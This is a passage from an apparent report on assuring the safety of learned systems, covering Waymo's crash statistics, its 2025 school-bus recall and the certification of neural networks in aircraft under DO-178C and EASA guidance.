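*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) expressed broader doubts in January. Its title is still right about deaths, but it is now hard to defend for Waymo's injury record on city streets, since the IIHS study in July reached a similar result to Waymo's by a different method. The title is easier to defend for other companies, because they publish few or no mileage figures and no federal rule requires them to. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) describes the cars as safer "on a limited scale" and calls for better federal monitoring.

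### The software changes while the miles add up

The formula treats the crash rate as constant. But Waymo's driverless miles go back to 2020, and each version of its software drove only a fraction of them. Waymo combines the versions because separating them would leave too few crashes for each. It points out that researchers studying automatic braking also combine systems from several manufacturers. Combining versions is fine for finding out whether robotaxis have been safer so far, but a regulator may need to know whether the newest release is safe.

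A bad release would show up sooner in injury crashes than in fatal crashes, which are much rarer. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles up to the end of March, so the fleet drove about 17 million miles a month in the following quarter. If each release lasts a month, it would be in about 11 injury crashes at Waymo's usual rate and about 64 at the human rate, so staff would notice a release that drove as badly as people do within a week or two. At the human rate for fatal crashes, the expected number in a month is only 0.37, so a release as deadly as human drivers would have a 69% chance of going the whole month without one.

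The older miles are still evidence of how well Waymo's process for approving releases works. If many versions passed the company's twelve criteria and then did well on the road, the next one to pass will probably do well too. Waymo makes a similar argument, and treats the crash record as a check on its safety case. The argument is weaker when conditions change. For example, the cities in the record have no appreciable snow, so the record provides little evidence of how well the criteria would catch a problem with driving in snow.

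### Getting by with fewer miles

Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce the driving needed. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed such methods and found that all of them had missing steps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace tests on real roads.

Conservative Bayesian inference combines the miles driven with what assessors already believe. Xingyu Zhao and colleagues applied it to self-driving cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible crash rate, which nobody can justify in detail. The conservative version requires much less detail and assumes the worst about whatever the assessors haven't specified.

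Suppose the assessors are 90% sure that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate, r. In the worst case, the rate is exactly a tenth if they are right, and only just above r if they are wrong, because that is the hardest kind of bad car to detect. After n miles without a death, their confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers should be no lower than:

0.9e^(−0.1rn) ÷ (0.9e^(−0.1rn) + 0.1e^(−rn))

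At Kalra and Paddock's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, assessors using this approach reach 95% confidence after about 76 million miles instead of 275 million. If they start out only 50% sure, they need about 300 million. The saving therefore comes entirely from their initial confidence, which has to rest on evidence such as hazard analysis and testing. That evidence is hardest to get for learned components.

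The same approach can deal with updates. If the assessors are 90% sure that a new version is no worse than the old one, then in the worst case the old miles can raise their confidence in the new version only to about 90%, however many miles there are. Any further confidence has to come from testing the new version.

In a scenario-based estimate, engineers calculate the risk from each scenario and add up the results. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van once every 50,000 miles, and simulations suggest that one such encounter in 10,000 would be fatal, that scenario contributes 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced each driver with its software. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond.

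Reconstructions like these give useful evidence about deaths without waiting for them to happen. But they include only crashes that human drivers had. A robotaxi can also kill in ways that a person rarely would. Cruise's car could have killed a woman this way when it drove off with her underneath it. A sum over scenarios has a similar gap, because it leaves out any scenario that nobody has thought of.

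Near-miss models estimate the number of crashes from events that are common enough to count, such as hard braking or a very narrow gap. But the ratio of near misses to crashes may differ between robotaxis and people, as the ratio of injury crashes to more serious ones does. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for each one with a serious injury or death, while Waymo has had 61. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious ones, more than three times the actual number. For another company's cars, the same method could underestimate serious crashes.

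A car may also fail to record its most dangerous near misses. If it never detected the pedestrian it almost hit, its log will show an uneventful trip unless somebody reviews the raw video. When companies do find these events, they learn about dangerous driving that crash rates leave out, such as passing a stopped school bus without hurting anyone.

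## The school bus recall: when an update undoes an approval

In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to pick up or drop off children. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and the stop sign on its side is extended, because children may be crossing the road. None of these incidents caused a collision, so they did not appear in Waymo's crash figures. Waymo traced the fault to a single software release.

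### The release of 20 August 2025

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which US manufacturers report a defect. Its cars had long included features to avoid holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's signals were still active.

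Waymo didn't say whether it had retrained a neural network or changed the predictions in some other way. Prediction is often a learned component in automated cars, as it was in Cruise's. Engineers have to retest the car either way, but retraining makes this harder because nobody can read through the change.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues the release, which most of the fleet receives in mid-September |
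| 22 September | In the first known event, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on before the stop arm is in |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report from Atlanta |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to issue a hotfix, an update outside the normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | The hotfix reaches all affected cars in stages |
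| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

The Atlanta incident was also on 22 September, though it isn't clear whether it was Waymo's first known event. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a driverless car came out of a side street to the right of the bus and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

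The recall changed nothing in the cars, because Waymo owned them all and had already updated them. Waymo may not have filed it entirely on its own initiative. On 24 November, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, had asked the company whether it had a fix and planned a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. The Austin school district counted 19 violations recorded by its bus cameras between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. So at least seven of the 19 aren't among Waymo's 12. Some may have happened before most cars had the new release, and others may have had a different cause.

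Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports the district's complaint that five of the 19 violations it reported came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo said that updates were in place. In one violation, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The last cars didn't receive the hotfix until 17 November, so these five incidents are weaker evidence against it than they seem, but they do show that Waymo reassured the district too early.

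### Incidents after the fix

By January 2026 the district had documented 23 incidents, according to Education Week (2026). Some happened after the recall, and the slow rollout can't explain those. The NTSB opened its own investigation, and its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of the later cases.

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January, a school bus stopped on an undivided street in Austin and extended its two stop arms. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who gives driverless cars information or advice from elsewhere: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus before the assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo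 car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and another car followed it.

The NTSB hasn't explained why the assistant gave the wrong answer. The video may have been unclear, or the four cars that had already driven past may have misled the assistant. Either way, this incident looks different from the August fault, because the software had stopped the car correctly and a person's answer made it move. The hotfix could have worked as intended without preventing this incident.

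On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the query is not a finding that the fix failed, and that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

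The fix could have helped a lot even if most incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before 17 November 2025, and about 35 school weeks passed between then and the query. At a constant two million miles a week, the fleet would have driven 18 million miles before that date and 70 million after it. The rate of incidents per mile could have fallen by almost three-quarters while the count still rose. But a complete fix should have left almost no incidents, so either this one was inadequate or the cars were also passing buses for other reasons.

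Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no school bus citations since March. If so, the later changes may have worked better than the hotfix. According to The Verge, the company had collected data on Austin's buses in December 2025, and its safety chief told a Senate hearing that the data included different lighting patterns and conditions. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it. The NTSB's final report may establish the causes. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the report to take 12 to 24 months.

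### Two sound requirements in conflict

In STPA terms, the unsafe control action is a command to drive past a school bus while its signals are active. The software ends the stop too soon, which is an error of duration. The hazard is a car moving where children may be crossing.

The software had to stay stopped for a school bus with active signals and also get out of the way of priority vehicles, and these two requirements led to that command in autumn 2025. Both are sensible, and San Francisco had complained about robotaxis that did too little to make way for priority vehicles. The requirements conflict when the priority vehicle is the school bus itself, and then the software needs a rule about which comes first.

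Until August the missing rule seems to have done little harm, probably because the software rarely calculated that it was blocking a school bus. The new predictions made this more common. They may have been more accurate on average than the old ones, so a test of the prediction software alone could have shown an improvement. The hotfix added the missing rule by giving priority to staying stopped.

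An analyst could have found this conflict without knowing the prediction method, by listing every feature that can make a stopped car move and asking when moving would be dangerous. This is easier to say in hindsight, because if a car has 20 such features and rules, there are 190 pairs to check, most of which will turn out to be harmless. Wendy Ju, an expert on human-robot interaction at Cornell Tech, told The Verge that it's hard to know what to design around without some understanding of everything that might happen. That is a fair defence for missing strange events, but a stopped school bus is common in American cities and has its own traffic law.

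In the January incident, the control loop also included the remote assistant. The car sends the assistant a question and some video, and the answer changes the car's process model. Analysts would have to ask how each answer could be wrong and what would follow. A single "no" was enough to end the stop, even though a wrong "no" can send the car towards a child, while a wrong "yes" delays an empty car until the bus leaves.

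Even very reliable assistants will sometimes make this mistake. If the fleet sent 1,000 such questions a week and assistants answered 99.9% correctly, they would give about one wrong answer a week. A second assistant would help less than an independent check would, because both would be watching the same video. A safer design would let an assistant prolong a stop but not end one while the car's software still detects a stop arm. The car could then get stuck behind a bus with a broken arm, and Waymo would have to send somebody to move the car.

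NHTSA had asked about this almost six weeks before the incident. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December, the agency told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around school buses and the criteria by which the software or an assistant may decide to pass one.

### Whether Waymo's criteria could have caught it

The August version had presumably passed Waymo's twelve criteria. Waymo hasn't published the results, so any explanation of how the fault got through has to be inferred from the criteria.

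The rules-of-the-road criterion was the most likely to catch the defect, but the car would have passed a test scenario that ended as soon as it stopped for the bus. To expose the defect, the simulation had to continue until the bus pulled in its stop arm, perhaps a minute later, and include whatever made the software calculate that the car was in the way.

The impeded progress criterion could have made matters worse, because it penalises improper stops, and a car that leaves a school bus early spends less time stopped in the road. If staff looked at the two criteria separately, they could have seen slightly better progress and no clear change in rule-breaking. Collision avoidance tests wouldn't have helped either unless a simulated child stepped out at the wrong moment.

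The time of year may also have contributed. Engineers preparing a release for 20 August would have done much of their recent driving during the summer holidays, when few school buses are on the road. Older recordings would still include school buses, but someone had to choose those recordings for the test.

### Testing the whole car again

The school bus fault appeared only when the new predictions interacted with an older feature, so testing the changed part alone would have missed it. Engineers therefore have to retest the whole driving system after changing one part, although they can't repeat every mile it has driven.

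One method is to run the old and new versions on the same recordings and list the scenes in which they behave differently. If they differ once every 1,000 miles, a week of the fleet's driving in 2025 would produce 2,000 such scenes. Staff could first review the most dangerous differences, such as those where the old version stays stopped and the new one moves. The comparison works well for a stopped school bus, which stays where it is whatever the robotaxi does, but less well in scenes where other drivers would have reacted to the new behaviour, because a recording can't show their reaction.

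Engineers can also write the rule as an automatic check that flags every simulated run in which a car passes a school bus with its stop arm out. The check doesn't depend on which component changed or why the car moved. It needs exceptions, such as when a police officer waves the car past. Medical regulators can agree in advance on the tests an updated model must pass, and a road regulator could similarly ask for checks like this one.

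Testing a release on a targeted set of recordings finds faults much more efficiently than ordinary driving. If a release passes the bus in 1% of encounters, 300 varied recordings of stopped school buses have a 95% chance of revealing the fault. A staged rollout, in which a company first gives a new version to a few cars, would take far longer. The cars received 12 citations in roughly 18 million miles, or one every 1.5 million. By the formula for a clean record, they would have to drive about 4.5 million miles for a 95% chance of at least one citation. If 5% of the fleet had the new version, those cars would take 45 weeks to drive that far.

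This calculation is too pessimistic to the extent that Waymo's staff notice violations that nobody tickets, as they did on 22 September. If such events were ten times as common as citations, the same 5% would need four or five weeks. Staged rollout is still best at catching frequent faults. In this case, the first known event came about a week after Waymo had given the release to most of the fleet.

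Field monitoring found the problem, and engineers identified the cause within weeks. But 38 days passed between the first known event and the decision to issue a hotfix, and another 18 before every car had it. Monitoring is also harder when the software classifies its own behaviour as correct. If a car drives on because its software calculates that it is blocking a bus, the software would have no error to log, so something outside it has to detect the violation, as the cameras on the buses did in Austin.

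An Austin official named Pickford told The Texas Tribune (2026) that "the Waymos were not learning," and that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket. The software in the cars stays fixed between releases, so a ticket has no effect on their driving until engineers change the software. But a release with a good fix can reach thousands of cars within two weeks, faster than any system of fines could correct that many human drivers.

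### Why the crash record looked good

At Waymo's usual rate, the fleet would have had about 12 injury crashes during those 18 million miles for reasons unrelated to school buses. Schools in Austin and Atlanta documented 25 violations in total. If one in a hundred violations had injured a child, an alarming rate, the expected number of extra injuries would be 0.25, too few to notice among the 12 injury crashes.

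Waymo stressed in NHTSA's recall report that no collisions had occurred, and that the sensors and software for avoiding pedestrians kept working as the cars passed the buses. Those systems reduce the risk, because a slow car can brake for a child it detects. But one reason the law requires drivers to stop is that a child can step out from behind the bus, hidden from drivers and cameras until it is too late to brake.

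The Safety Board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Waymo's cars may well compare favourably, since five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January weren't Waymo's. To make the comparison, outsiders would need to know how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars had encountered. Twenty violations would be 0.2% of 10,000 encounters but 4% of 500. NHTSA asked for the number of encounters in its December letter, and Waymo hasn't made it public.

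### The construction-zone recalls

Waymo had a similar problem with roadworks in 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

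In June Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. It said the software had failed to recognise the construction zones, had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. The affected versions went back to March 2022, so this wasn't a regression from one recent release. But the second explanation resembles the school bus fault, in which the software also put a sensible aim above a more important one. Waymo updated the software and began returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

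*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. The recall that followed covered 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

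In both cases, incidents continued after Waymo had addressed the causes it knew about. The April measures dealt with cars that missed closure signs, but in May cars drove in between cones. The school bus hotfix resolved a conflict between two features, but in January a remote assistant's answer led to the same violation. Replaying the autumn incidents to test the hotfix could have produced perfect results without testing remote assistance. Before closing a recall, a company should have to test every way its analysts can find that the unsafe action could happen, including ways that involve its own staff.

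Waymo temporarily took its cars off freeways within a day of the May incidents, but it refused the Austin district's request to pause service while children were travelling to and from school. The pause would have been more disruptive because it would have shut down the service for part of every school day, whereas a robotaxi can usually take a slower route around a freeway. Waymo could perhaps have kept its cars off the main bus routes at those hours until it had evidence that the fix worked.

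## Neural networks in aircraft: proof, coverage and certification

Waymo found the cause of its school bus fault only after its cars had driven past children. Aircraft makers have less freedom to learn from faults in service, because a regulator has to approve an airliner's software before the plane carries passengers. The usual evidence for approval requires engineers to trace each behaviour to the code that produces it, which they can't do for a learned component.

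### How aircraft software earns approval

Engineers begin by asking what would happen if a function failed or misled the pilots. The worst effect determines the software's assurance level. DO-178C, the standard that American and European regulators accept for airborne software, specifies the evidence needed for each level.

| Worst effect of a failure | Level | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
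| Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | A | Every condition, shown to change a decision by itself |
| Hazardous | B | Every decision, both ways |
| Major | C | Every statement in the code |
| Minor | D | No coverage requirement |
| None | E | The standard sets no requirements |

At the higher levels, developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They also trace the code back to the requirements to make sure the program contains no code that the requirements don't call for. Then they run the tests and measure which parts of the code ran, which is called structural coverage.

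Suppose a horn must sound if the wheels are up and the aircraft is below 500 feet. One test with both conditions true executes every statement. Level B requires a second test in which the horn stays silent. Level A requires three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the wheels up, and one with only the altitude below 500 feet. If the tests written from the requirements never reach a line of code, the developers have either forgotten a test or written code that no requirement calls for.

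No feasible test can show directly that software fails less than once in a billion hours, so the standard relies on this discipline instead. The discipline works reasonably well for ordinary software because each behaviour comes from a specific part of the code.

### Full coverage of a tiny network

Now imagine a drone with a network of two artificial neurons. It receives the distance d to another aircraft, in kilometres, and should sound an alarm whenever d is below 4. Training has produced these formulas:

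- h₁ = max(0, 4 − d)
- h₂ = max(0, 2 − d)
- score = h₁ − 3h₂

The alarm sounds if the score is above zero. The "max" step, which engineers call a ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

| Distance | h₁ | h₂ | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 3 km | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1.5 km | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.5 km | 3.5 | 1.5 | −1 | No |

The program that runs the network is a short loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative numbers with zero. The tests at 5 and 3 km execute every line and take every branch both ways, which is enough coverage even for level A. The network gives the right answer in both tests, but the alarm is silent whenever the other aircraft is within 1 km.

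A stricter assessor might ask for tests that switch each neuron both on and off. Adding the 1.5 km test meets that requirement, and the network passes the new test too.

The fault is in the number −3. If training had produced −1 instead, the alarm would work at every distance below 4 km, with the same code and coverage. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of the aerospace companies Leonardo, Airbus and Collins point out that a single test case can give 100% coverage of a neural network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. They also note that developers can't trace requirements to individual weights, so the other half of the DO-178C method fails as well.

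### Proving a property of ACAS Xu

For a network this small, engineers can replace sampling with proof. Each neuron is either on or off, so two neurons allow at most four combinations, and a person can check them all. Within each combination, the network reduces to a linear formula. When d is below 2 km, for example, both neurons are on and the score is 2d − 2, which is negative when d is below 1 km.

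The best-known real case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. Its designers first calculated a lookup table with a score for each of five instructions, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for an aircraft's computer, so researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in under 3 megabytes. The software selects a network based on the previous instruction and the time left before the two aircraft lose vertical separation.

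Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons. Each neuron can be on or off, so there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (2017), from Stanford University, presents a solver that avoids checking most of them. To prove a property, the solver searches for a counterexample, an input that meets the property's conditions but gives the wrong output. If none exists, the property holds.

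*Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that, apart from its ReLUs, a network consists of linear formulas, which standard software handles easily. Reluplex therefore starts by allowing a neuron's output to be inconsistent with its input, and corrects these inconsistencies as it goes. It splits a neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case only when the corrections don't resolve the inconsistency, and many neurons never need splitting.

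One of the properties concerns an aircraft close ahead. Let ρ be its distance in feet, θ its direction as seen from the drone, and ψ its heading relative to the drone's, with both angles in radians. The speeds of the drone and the other aircraft, v₁ and v₂, are in feet per second. The property is:

If 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v₁ ≥ 980 and v₂ ≥ 960, then the score for "clear of conflict" is greater than the lowest of the other four scores.

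The system picks the instruction with the lowest score. If a fast aircraft is almost directly ahead and flying almost straight at the drone, the network must not give "clear of conflict" the lowest score.

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft close ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Aircraft close ahead, moving away but slower than the drone: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
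| Aircraft distant and much slower: the "clear" score stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| Same situation: "clear" never gets the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated in 35 |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: "clear" or another weak left | 1 | Violated |

The team also checked five other properties on one network each, proving four and running out of time on the fifth.

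The first proof covers all of the infinitely many inputs in its range, which no number of test flights could do. But the range is narrow. At these speeds, the two aircraft would cover the distance between them in less than a second. The violations are also useful, because each comes with an input that engineers can examine. In the fourth row, engineers would probably find needless turns away from distant aircraft, which are less dangerous than failing to prevent a collision.

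Proving all ten properties would not establish that they were the right ones. For ACAS Xu, engineers can at least look for other errors by comparing the networks with the table.

### From five inputs to a camera

A camera-based landing aid has neither of these advantages. A one-megapixel colour image contains about three million input values, compared with five for ACAS Xu. The harder problem is stating the property to be proved. Engineers can write "closer than 1,800 feet" as an inequality, but they cannot write a formula over pixel values for "runway", just as they could not for "person" on the garage camera. Without that formula, the solver has no property to prove.

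Engineers can prove a more modest property: if each pixel in one photograph of a runway becomes up to 1% brighter or darker, the network's estimate of the runway's position hardly moves. The proof rules out some strange behaviour on slightly altered versions of that photograph, but it doesn't cover the next photograph, or the same runway in snow.

Tools for these proofs have improved a lot since 2017. At VNN-COMP, an annual competition for them, the best programs now settle ACAS Xu questions in under two minutes each, and the tests have included an image classifier with about 138 million weights. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the older method to convolutional networks, which engineers often use for images. But proofs about large image networks mostly concern small changes to particular pictures, so faster tools haven't removed the problem of defining a runway.

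Rounding can also undermine a proof. Proofs usually treat numbers as exact, but computers store only a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding the 1 gives the correct answer, 1. Two processors that add a network's numbers in different orders can therefore get slightly different scores. If the scores for turning left and turning right are almost tied, the drone may turn left on one processor and right on the other.

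*Reluplex* and many later solvers also round, because they use floating-point arithmetic for speed. In 2021 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology exploited these rounding errors to construct images that a network misclassified, even though a verification program had certified that it would not. Engineers can guard against such errors by proving that the gap between the correct instruction's score and the next best score is larger than the largest possible rounding error.

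### Europe's route: assuring the learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has concentrated on how developers produce a network. It first studied a camera-based landing aid jointly with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up. AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021) describes a 136-page sequel meant to develop the main idea, "learning assurance", and prepare for the first applications.

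Learning assurance means planned work that gives enough confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The network must then perform as required, including on inputs it has not met before. For the landing aid, the work would go roughly as follows:

1. Engineers define the operational design domain, including the runways, weather, light and approach angles, and write the network's requirements.
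2. They collect and label images, check them for gaps, and separate the training images from those for testing.
3. They train the network and record the data and settings, so that an auditor can trace how they produced that version.
4. They freeze the weights and test the network on the independent images.
5. They convert it to run on the aircraft's computer, and show that the conversion has not made it worse.
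6. They test the complete landing aid against the original requirements.

Engineers usually draw software development as a V, with design down one side and testing up the other. Learning assurance adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. The sequence resembles AMLAS but puts more emphasis on the conversion in step 5, where rounding can change a network that has already passed its tests.

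Step 2 is the hardest to complete. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) describes an industry panel at which Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air taxi company Joby Aviation said developers must prove that their data fully represent the weather, lighting and geometry in which the aircraft operates. He thought this was hard but manageable with rigour and documentation.

Durand's optimism is more reasonable for runways than for pedestrians. Runways have standard markings, surveyors have measured them, and an airline knows which ones it uses, so a developer could collect images of every runway on an approved list. But nobody can list every combination of glare, standing water, snow and construction equipment, so even careful developers can miss some.

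EASA also expects developers to explain a network's outputs to auditors and pilots as far as they can. If they can't fully explain the network's internal workings, EASA expects additional safety measures.

### A guarantee of less than 1,053% error

EASA's guidance also calls for a generalisation bound, a mathematical limit on how often a network will be wrong on new inputs. One of the simplest bounds in learning theory is:

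true error ≤ training error + √((b × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2n)

Here b is the number of bits needed to store the weights, n is the number of training images, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The formula assumes that developers drew the images independently from the same conditions the aircraft will meet.

Suppose the landing aid's network has a million weights of 32 bits each, so b is 32 million. Its developers trained it on 100,000 images and want 95% confidence, so δ is 0.05. Then b × ln 2 is about 22.2 million, and ln(1/δ) is about 3. Dividing their sum by 200,000 gives about 111, and the square root of that is about 10.5. Even if the network made no errors on the training images, the formula would guarantee only that its error rate on new images is below about 1,053%, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%. To reduce the margin to one percentage point,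 the developers would need about 111 billion images.

The bound is this loose because it has to hold for every network that 32 million bits can describe, including those that memorise the training images. Researchers have derived much tighter bounds by taking more account of which networks training produces. Some fall below 100%, but they are usually still much higher than the error rates developers measure.

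A held-out test set gives a far better guarantee. If the frozen network makes no errors on 10,000 independent test images, its developers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.03%, however many weights it has. But frames from the same video aren't independent. At 20 frames a second, 10,000 frames cover just over eight minutes, or perhaps five landings, possibly on one runway in the same weather. The developers would need about 300,000 independent landings without an error to show that the landing aid misleads pilots on fewer than one landing in 100,000.

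A bound also stops applying when conditions change, so it can't protect against the distribution shift that worries assessors most. EASA commissioned a two-year project, MLEAP, to look for practical ways to meet its requirements. According to EASA's summary, the project investigated whether data are representative, what developers can guarantee about generalisation, and how robust the models are.

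### The rules in December 2026

Regulators have responded to these limits by starting with less critical functions. EASA will initially accept learned components only below levels A and B, and only if developers have trained them in advance on labelled data. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not allow developers to be less rigorous just because the network is a small part of a larger system.

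EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. It would create general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, covering systems that assist people or work with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal is supposed to apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026.

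In June 2026 the agency published a draft of its next guidance document, which covers systems that operate with little or no human intervention as well as those that assist pilots (EASA, 2026). In its paper to a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, which describes the draft, EASA also warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough (EASA, 2026), as Uber's crash in Tempe had shown for self-driving cars.

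Developers are also waiting for a technical standard from two industry bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It sets out a development process similar to EASA's W. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for the two higher levels. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026.

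The US regulator, the FAA, has chosen to learn from individual applications before writing general rules. Its 2024 roadmap contains principles but no detailed requirements. The agency settles new questions with each applicant in a document called an issue paper. In late September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on AI or any other subject.

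The FAA is also concerned that the draft standard concentrates on the development process instead of the finished network. Bezzecchi and colleagues list what the FAA wants applicants to measure, including the network's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. The criticism is fair because developers could document every step of training the two-neuron alarm and still produce one that goes silent at 0.5 km. But a regulator needs evidence about the process as well as the network, because tests of the finished network are only as reliable as the test data, and the process requirements are meant to make those data trustworthy.

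*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year US project, concludes that the methods still need significant advances. It also examines run-time assurance, in which a separate monitor watches the system in flight and can switch to a safer alternative.

### What regulators have approved

The clearest example of an approved system is a runway warning system for an Embraer aircraft. Brazil's aviation regulator, ANAC, announced special requirements for AI in aircraft, including neural networks, when it approved the system in December 2025 (ANAC, 2025). During an approach, the system repeatedly calculates whether the aircraft can stop on the runway, using its speed, weight, flap setting, braking capability and the runway's condition. If it can't, the system warns the pilots, who can abandon the landing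 or, after touchdown, brake differently (Air Data News, *EASA approves runway overrun warning system for Embraer E2 jets*).

EASA approved the system for Embraer's E2 airliners in July 2026. AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) mentions only "predictive algorithms", so it doesn't establish that the European approval covers a neural network. If the approval does cover one, it would fit Dubois's earlier forecast, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, that runway warning systems might be EASA's first AI approvals.

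In the United States, Collins Aerospace developed a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilots. Collins chose a level D function to test the approval process at little risk. After more than a year of work with the company, the FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how the network can meet the existing rules. This shows that the case-by-case route can work for a minor function, but it is little evidence that it would work for a network that could cause a crash.

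Collins's network also replaces a conventional algorithm that needs more computing power, so its engineers, like the designers of ACAS Xu, can calculate the right answer for as many inputs as they like and compare it with the network's output. The Embraer system works from a few measured quantities, and engineers can check it against the physics of braking, but they have no such reference for a camera that looks for other aircraft.

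Daedalean has tried to get approval for a camera system of this kind at level C. AIN (2025) reported that by June 2025 the company had completed two of four audits and expected approval by the end of the year. That August, Destinus announced that it would acquire Daedalean, according to the pilots' association AOPA. No approval had become public by early December 2026.

All these networks have fixed weights, so a developer who discovers a dangerous gap in the training data must go back through the approval process to correct it. Durand would like developers to be able to update trained models periodically without full recertification, but said regulators and industry still have to agree on how.

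## Medical AI: trials, hospital validation and planned updates

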